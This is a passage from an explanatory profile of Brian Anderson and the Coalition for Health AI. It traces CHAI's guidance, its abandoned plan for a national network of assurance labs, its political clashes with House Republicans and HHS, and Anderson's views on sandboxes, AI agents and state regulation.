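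Few people would object to these principles, but version 1.0 stated them only in general terms. A developer could learn from it that a sepsis model should be fair, but would need more detailed guidance on which measure of fairness to use and how large a gap between groups was acceptable. Anderson said in June 2023 that CHAI would spend the next six to ten months writing technical guides. Readers had also asked for more examples for medical device makers and insurers, since the Blueprint concentrated on hospitals. The Blueprint proposed independent laboratories to test the tools and public registries to list them, but neither existed yet.

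The Blueprint's largest gap was generative AI, software that produces text or images. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after CHAI posted its draft. Testers can compare a sepsis model's predictions with what happened to the patients, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time and invent facts. Anderson said that "No one really knows" the right way to test such models. CHAI announced its first working group on the problem in March 2024, eleven months after the Blueprint.

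### From MITRE to chief executive

CHAI grew from ten members to more than 150 organisations by April 2023 and more than 1,300 by March 2024, while Anderson was trying to manage it alongside his job at MITRE. He had hoped that MITRE would run CHAI, but it declined because of possible conflicts with its duty to represent the government's interests, according to *The government can’t ensure artificial intelligence is safe*, Ruth Reader's POLITICO profile of December 2024. This is the only account of the refusal, though it is plausible. Although MITRE had operated the COVID-19 Healthcare Coalition, that group was responding to an emergency and had banned payments. CHAI was about to charge companies for membership while advising on products that MITRE's government clients might regulate.

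On 4 March 2024 the Coalition for Health AI (2024) named Anderson its first chief executive, and he left MITRE. He thanked MITRE for "helping to invest in standing up CHAI". He still held the post in December 2026, when Hughes (2026) interviewed him for *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*.

Halamka chaired the first board, and Pencina was its secretary and treasurer. The other voting members were Saria, Shah, Horvitz, Morgan Cheatham of the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners, and Jennifer Goldsack, who ran the nonprofit Digital Medicine Society. Two federal health officials had non-voting seats. Several voting members had a commercial interest in health AI: Saria had founded an AI company, Horvitz worked for Microsoft, and Cheatham's firm invested in start-ups. CHAI set up an advisory board for patients and communities, but Goldsack and a Google executive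 chaired it.

Anyone interested could join, and CHAI planned to introduce fees later that year, so 1,300 is a poor measure of how many organisations were doing any work. By December 2024 the total was nearly 3,000 (Leonard and Cirruzzo, 2024, *The man behind health AI assurance efforts*). Annual fees then ranged from $5,000 for small companies to $250,000 for larger ones.

CHAI's founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, also pledged $1.25 million, according to an agreement a reporter obtained for Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. It is unclear whether each pledged that sum or they pledged it together. One start-up told the reporter that some young companies share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a fee, on terms CHAI has not disclosed.

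### Other appointments

Anderson's membership in the OECD expert group is well documented. The OECD classes him as a business representative, although CHAI is a nonprofit.

POLITICO reported that Anderson once advised the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research for the US government, and later sought its money to develop tools for evaluating AI. No official source confirms the advisory role, which may have been part of his job at MITRE. ARPA-H's deputy director, Susan Monarez, belonged to a government advisory board at CHAI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Coalition for Health AI Names CEO, Directors, Advisory Boards*. The announcement now on CHAI's website doesn't include that board, so CHAI may have edited it since.

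The Milken Institute, a think tank, says in its speaker biography, *Brian Anderson*, that Anderson led much of MITRE's pandemic work and worked closely with the White House COVID task force. Schiavone reports that MITRE advised the task force on treatments. Anderson probably can't be credited with leading more than "much of" MITRE's work, because colleagues also had leading roles. Schnitzer co-chaired MITRE's main coalition, and James O'Neal led its plasma work with Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme to speed up vaccines and treatments.

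## What has he done and argued for as CEO?

Anderson spent his first year as chief executive promoting a national network of independent assurance labs that would test health AI tools and publish the results. CHAI gave up on the network in early 2025 and turned to helping hospitals manage the tools they already had. Anderson also had to defend CHAI in Washington, first against House Republicans and then against the Trump administration's health officials.

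### The assurance lab proposal

The Blueprint, CHAI's 2023 guidance, had mentioned such labs as a possible next step. Anderson and eight co-authors set out a fuller plan in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024), which the medical journal JAMA published online on 20 December 2023. They argued that the country had plenty of advice on evaluating health AI but no public, nationwide way of doing it. The co-authors included two federal officials, ONC head Micky Tripathi and Troy Tazbaz of the FDA.

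Hospitals could hardly compare products, because researchers tested each one against different criteria. Much of the software, including tools for billing, scheduling and the early detection of disease, was also unregulated, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development of Assurance*.

Halamka and Cerrato (2024), in *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, list five kinds of evaluation that the network would carry out. For software that predicts sepsis, they might work like this:

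1. The lab runs the software on past patients' records and compares its warnings with what happened to them.
2. It repeats the comparison within groups, such as older patients or one ethnic group.
3. Doctors and nurses try the software with new patients, and the lab studies whether they can use it easily.
4. The lab simulates what would happen if a hospital acted on the warnings. If the software flags 60 patients a day and the nurses have time to check 20, most of the warnings will do no good, however accurate they are.
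5. Once a hospital has installed the software, the lab keeps checking its performance.

The lab would then write a report, which everyone, including patients, could read in a national registry. Labs could also help developers correct faults such as bias. That would be useful, but a lab would sometimes grade a product it had helped to fix.

Shah and colleagues considered leaving the work to the government, to companies or to each hospital. Halamka and Cerrato objected that small hospitals couldn't afford their own labs, and that labs run by large AI developers would be ethically doubtful. The JAMA article recommended starting with a few labs that would try different approaches.

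On 8 March 2024, four days after CHAI announced his appointment, Anderson told an audience that the coalition expected about 30 assurance labs to be running that year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. The labs would all use one testing framework and publish "report cards" on each model. He compared them to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on electrical goods, and to the car ratings in Consumer Reports.

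The comparison with electrical goods is a little too comforting. A toaster that passes its test will work much the same in any kitchen, but Anderson described AI models as "local" in his slides, and he said that hospitals would need outside testing and would also have to check the models on their own patients. Thirty labs by December was also a very ambitious target, because part of the framework they were supposed to share didn't exist yet. Anderson admitted that nobody had agreed on measures for generative AI.

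CHAI also developed a model card, a short standard document that works like the nutrition label on food. For the sepsis software, the card would state what it predicts and for whom, which patients' records the developer used to build it, how well it did in tests, and its known limits. If the card showed that the developer had tested the software only on adults, a hospital might keep it off the children's ward. CHAI's transparency standards matched those that ONC sets for certified health software, as Fox reported in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. The developer supplies the information on the card, so a buyer still has to trust the developer, without the check that an independent lab report would have provided.

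### Objections to the labs

CHAI planned to put labs to test AI models at member institutions such as Duke, Mayo Clinic and Stanford, according to Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit*. This raised a worry about conflicts of interest. In Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024), Anderson replied that labs should have no "commercial entanglements with the vendor" whose model they were testing.

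This rule is sensible, but it doesn't address competition. Some of the large health systems in CHAI were building AI businesses, and HIStalk's *Healthcare AI News 6/19/24* (2024) reported that this concerned Republican lawmakers. Mayo already had a lab, which Halamka said tested both commercial algorithms and Mayo's own. Such a lab could have no ties to a start-up and still belong to an organisation that would gain if the start-up's product failed.

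Critics including the venture capital firm a16z argued that companies like Google and Microsoft would use CHAI to control who could enter the market. Anderson says people mistake CHAI's interest in transparency for an ambition to be a gatekeeper, an answer he repeated to Fierce Healthcare in 2026. His co-founder Michael Pencina pointed out in 2024 that large technology companies had only one of the board's seven votes, and that CHAI had hundreds of start-up members.

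Pencina's count was correct, but it left out the other voting members with a commercial interest in health AI. A voluntary test can still shut a company out if hospitals refuse to buy anything that hasn't passed it. A fee that would be trivial for Google could be a serious expense for a firm with ten employees.

In October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas to discuss the labs. Fierce Healthcare reported that they were still asking who the customers would be, who would pay for testing, and how poorer hospitals would see the results. Anderson had promised a public registry and support for health systems "large and small, well-resourced, not well-resourced". The registry would have given poorer hospitals the results, but it wouldn't have covered the cost of the tests or of the checks each hospital had to make on its own patients.

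The last objection was that a tool's performance changes after the test. *A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide* cites analyses indicating that even FDA-cleared medical AI may do significantly worse outside the settings where developers built it. Shah and colleagues had included continuous monitoring in their plan to address this. But monitoring requires fresh data from every hospital that uses the tool, and the hospitals would have to do much of that work whatever a central lab did.

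### The House Republicans and two departures

At a House hearing in 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican and a doctor, asked whether the FDA would outsource certification to CHAI. She said the arrangement "does not pass the smell test" and showed signs of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. She noted that Google and Microsoft were founding members and that some of CHAI's leaders worked for Mayo Clinic, which by her count had more than 200 AI tools in use.

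On 18 June 2024, Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA to ask about its role in the labs and how the labs fitted with the agency's legal authority to approve medical devices. They supported the FDA's aims but warned it against handing its responsibilities to groups that gave small businesses no place in their governance.

Tripathi and Tazbaz gave up their non-voting seats on CHAI's board about three weeks later. Tripathi told Fierce Healthcare that he had become HHS's chief AI officer, which could create conflicts, and that his exit was "not a reflection at all on CHAI". The FDA said it no longer needed to be involved at that level. Anderson thanked both men on LinkedIn and said CHAI would keep working with its federal partners. The timing suggests that the letter played some part, particularly for the FDA, which only two weeks earlier had described such collaborations as regular practice,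 though Tripathi's new job was itself a good reason for him to leave.

Tazbaz directed the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence from 30 January 2023, according to FDA (2023), and MedTech Dive gave him the same title when he left the agency. The unit is part of the Center for Devices and Radiological Health, which regulates medical devices. Fierce Healthcare reported in its 2026 investigation that Tazbaz led the larger centre, but Jeff Shuren was its head, according to *Check Up*, the testimony Cavazzoni, Marks and Shuren (2024) gave to Congress that May.

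The departures didn't end the dispute, partly because HHS kept promoting the labs. In September 2024 its deputy secretary, Andrea Palm, announced that the Biden administration would launch a national network. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that he didn't know what the announcement meant. Late that year four House Republicans, Miller-Meeks, Dan Crenshaw, Brett Guthrie and Jay Obernolte, wrote to Tripathi with eleven questions. They were "particularly troubled" by the prospect of fee-charging labs made up of competing companies.

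Days before Donald Trump took office in January 2025, HHS published an AI plan that cited the JAMA article and raised the possibility of using regulation to encourage public-private testing. CHAI had no power to require anything, but the plan gave the Republicans some reason to fear that the coalition's voluntary scheme might become mandatory.

### From labs to resource providers

By autumn 2024 Anderson had cut his forecast for the year from 30 labs to two. CHAI missed that target too. Its first testing arrangement came in late May 2025, with the company BeeKeeperAI, the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta.

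The two medical schools supplied patient data with identifying details removed. A company could then test its heart failure algorithm on those data inside EscrowAI, BeeKeeperAI's secure software. Secure software like this also helps with another objection to the labs, that developers would have to expose their intellectual property to academic hospitals. The data were nationally representative, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*, but a particular hospital couldn't learn from these tests whether the algorithm would work on its own patients.

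Within days CHAI announced four more partners: Signal1, LensAI (now Complira), ALIGNMT AI and Ferrum. It called all five companies assurance resource providers. Unlike BeeKeeperAI, the four newcomers help hospitals keep track of AI tools they already use. Mara Lederman, Signal1's chief operating officer, said hospitals' methods for overseeing a pilot project stop working as they go from 50 tools to 100 and then 300. Signal1's software can produce reports on a hospital's tools, including CHAI's model card.

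Anderson was slow to admit how much had changed. At a members' meeting at Stanford on 3 June 2025, he insisted that "the assurance labs are not dead", and he told Fierce Healthcare that the shift was a matter of "naming conventions". Some reporters were still confused in October, when *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*, in Becker's Hospital Review, credited CHAI with two established labs, perhaps counting the two medical schools.

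He later said more frankly that the labs had collapsed near the start of Trump's second term, after a series of conversations with hospitals. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models and couldn't afford to do the same for many more. Anderson said doctors and nurses most wanted help with "post-deployment monitoring," meaning checks on tools already in use, whereas CHAI had assumed they would most want help before buying a tool.

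This explanation is believable and fits the weakness that critics had seen in one-time tests, but it is probably incomplete. The network needed federal goodwill, and its prospects were poor under a new administration whose allies in Congress had spent months attacking it. Hospitals also still have to decide which tools to buy, and the American Heart Association is building a smaller lab with the company Dandelion Health to test AI for heart disease. *Misaligned by design*, a paper on primary care in the Nordic countries, borrows the substance of the JAMA plan but would give the work to medicines agencies and other bodies that already have a public mandate. That might avoid some of the conflicts that troubled CHAI's labs.

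Anderson's account of what happened to the original candidates is harder to accept. He had said at least 32 companies wanted to test AI tools for the network. When Fierce Healthcare asked whether he had told them the plan was over, he replied that many had become resource providers, and named Signal1 and ALIGNMT among others. But Signal1 began its formal relationship with CHAI in February 2025, and ALIGNMT and Complira joined that spring. Signal1 said it had probably been in contact earlier, so Anderson may be partly right. In February 2026, CHAI began rebranding the scheme as a "Partner Program" and told the companies to stop describing themselves as certified by CHAI.

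Most of this history comes from a Fierce Healthcare investigation, apparently published in February 2026. Its harshest judgements come from an anonymous executive who had worked closely with CHAI and said it had "thus far failed to deliver". The article discloses that the reporter accepted a job at a health AI company after starting work on the story, and says the company was not a source. The executive's anonymity and the reporter's new job are reasons to give the executive's opinions less weight. The main facts are more secure, because Anderson confirmed on the record that CHAI had dropped the labs and that the idea had been a misstep.

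### The break with HHS

Anderson thought he was on good terms with the new administration. CHAI met Trump's transition team days after the November 2024 election and several HHS agencies in the following months, at the government's request, he said. In July 2025, he attended the White House launch of Trump's AI Action Plan.

In October 2025 HHS publicly turned against CHAI. Jim O'Neill, the deputy secretary, told Politico "They don't speak for us" and described CHAI as a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups into joining, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. O'Neill and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, then wrote a Washington Examiner opinion article accusing CHAI of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body and calling it "a virtual and unethical syndicate". They said CHAI's ties to the Biden administration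 made it incapable of impartial guidance, and that HHS would not make taxpayers fund assurance labs. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, shared the article and also used the word "cartel".

O'Neill and Makary had a point about the ties. Two serving officials had co-written CHAI's main proposal and sat on its board while HHS was considering how to test health AI, and HHS later cited that proposal in its own plan. A company could reasonably have concluded that CHAI's approval would soon matter to the government. But both officials had left the board fifteen months before the article appeared, and CHAI had already dropped the labs. The passages that Fierce Healthcare quotes also include no example of a start-up that CHAI forced to join or kept out of the market, and the charge of a cartel can't be supported without one.

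Anderson responded mildly, writing to members that CHAI was "eager to learn more about the concerns from HHS". He later said the attack had surprised him. He continued to praise several senior health officials and the administration's support for data centres, AI evaluation and more varied data.

Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the dispute became public, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft gave up his board seat. Given the timing, the dispute was probably the reason. Anderson said that no hospitals or other care providers had left, and that new members included Emory and the University of Texas. CHAI now presents itself mainly as a voice for care providers. Together with the two departures, that weakens the complaint that big technology companies run it.

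O'Neill and Makary, who wrote the article, did not stay long in their posts. News outlets reported in February 2026 that O'Neill was leaving HHS, and Makary left the FDA in May, according to AJMC.

CHAI has meanwhile worked with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, on AI guidance, and has groups studying mental health chatbots and prior authorisation. In July 2026 it launched a programme to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026). In August it formed a group on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The group plans to write playbooks on defending against these models and using them for defence, according to Hughes (2026) in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*.

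Lederman, whose company is a CHAI partner, defended CHAI's frequent changes of direction by comparing it to a start-up. A start-up can drop a product that nobody wants, but hospitals plan around guidance for years. Fierce Healthcare found that CHAI often began new projects without saying what had happened to the old ones.

### Sandboxes, agents and state rules

With the labs gone, Anderson has looked to regulatory sandboxes to learn how AI performs in real care. A sandbox lets a company try a product under supervision and relaxed rules for a limited time. He has supported the SANDBOX Act, a bill by Senator Ted Cruz that would let AI companies seek temporary relief from federal regulations. Companies would remain liable under existing consumer laws and would have to report any harm to the government within 72 hours or lose their protection, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida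 think tank. The White House science office would also tell Congress each year which rules it could safely change.

In one such experiment in Utah, a company called Doctronic uses AI to help renew existing prescriptions, which could save patients a wait to see a doctor. A licensed practitioner still authorises every request in the current phase. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board nevertheless recommended suspending the programme, arguing that each renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. Anderson considers renewals a relatively low-risk use, but he told Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, that they are "not without risk", because a patient's latest blood results might be a reason to change or stop the drug.

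He is more worried about AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Hospitals have told CHAI they are "deeply concerned" about agents in high-risk care, and he thinks hospitals will need ways to monitor them. An agent that orders a drug can do harm before anyone reads its output, unlike a sepsis warning, which a nurse or doctor must act on.

Anderson also says that nobody knows how accurate such tools have to be. He asked whether 95% would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm, or 80%, or 70%. A single percentage isn't enough to judge a tool, because it lumps missed cases together with false alarms. Suppose that 5 of every 100 patients develop sepsis. Software that never gives a warning is right about the other 95, so it is 95% accurate even though it misses every case. Software that catches all five but also raises 20 false alarms is only 80% accurate, and most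 hospitals would much prefer it. A useful standard would have to set separate limits for missed cases and false alarms, and the right balance would depend on how many alarms the staff could handle.

States may well set different limits. Their legislatures considered more than 280 health AI bills in the first half of 2026, and by the end of July, 33 had become law in 22 states. Anderson expects hospitals to face a patchwork of rules for the next one to two years. He warned that technology companies facing 50 sets of requirements might decide that smaller states were "not worth it", and he hopes for an overarching federal framework. The SANDBOX Act wouldn't provide one, because it deals with exemptions from federal rules rather than differences between states.

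For now, CHAI is encouraging states to make their rules more consistent. This would also make their experiments more useful, because Ohio can't easily use Utah's results to make a decision if the two states measure different things. In his interview with Hughes on 2 December 2026, Anderson said the biggest obstacle for health AI was a lack of proof that the tools work, not policy.
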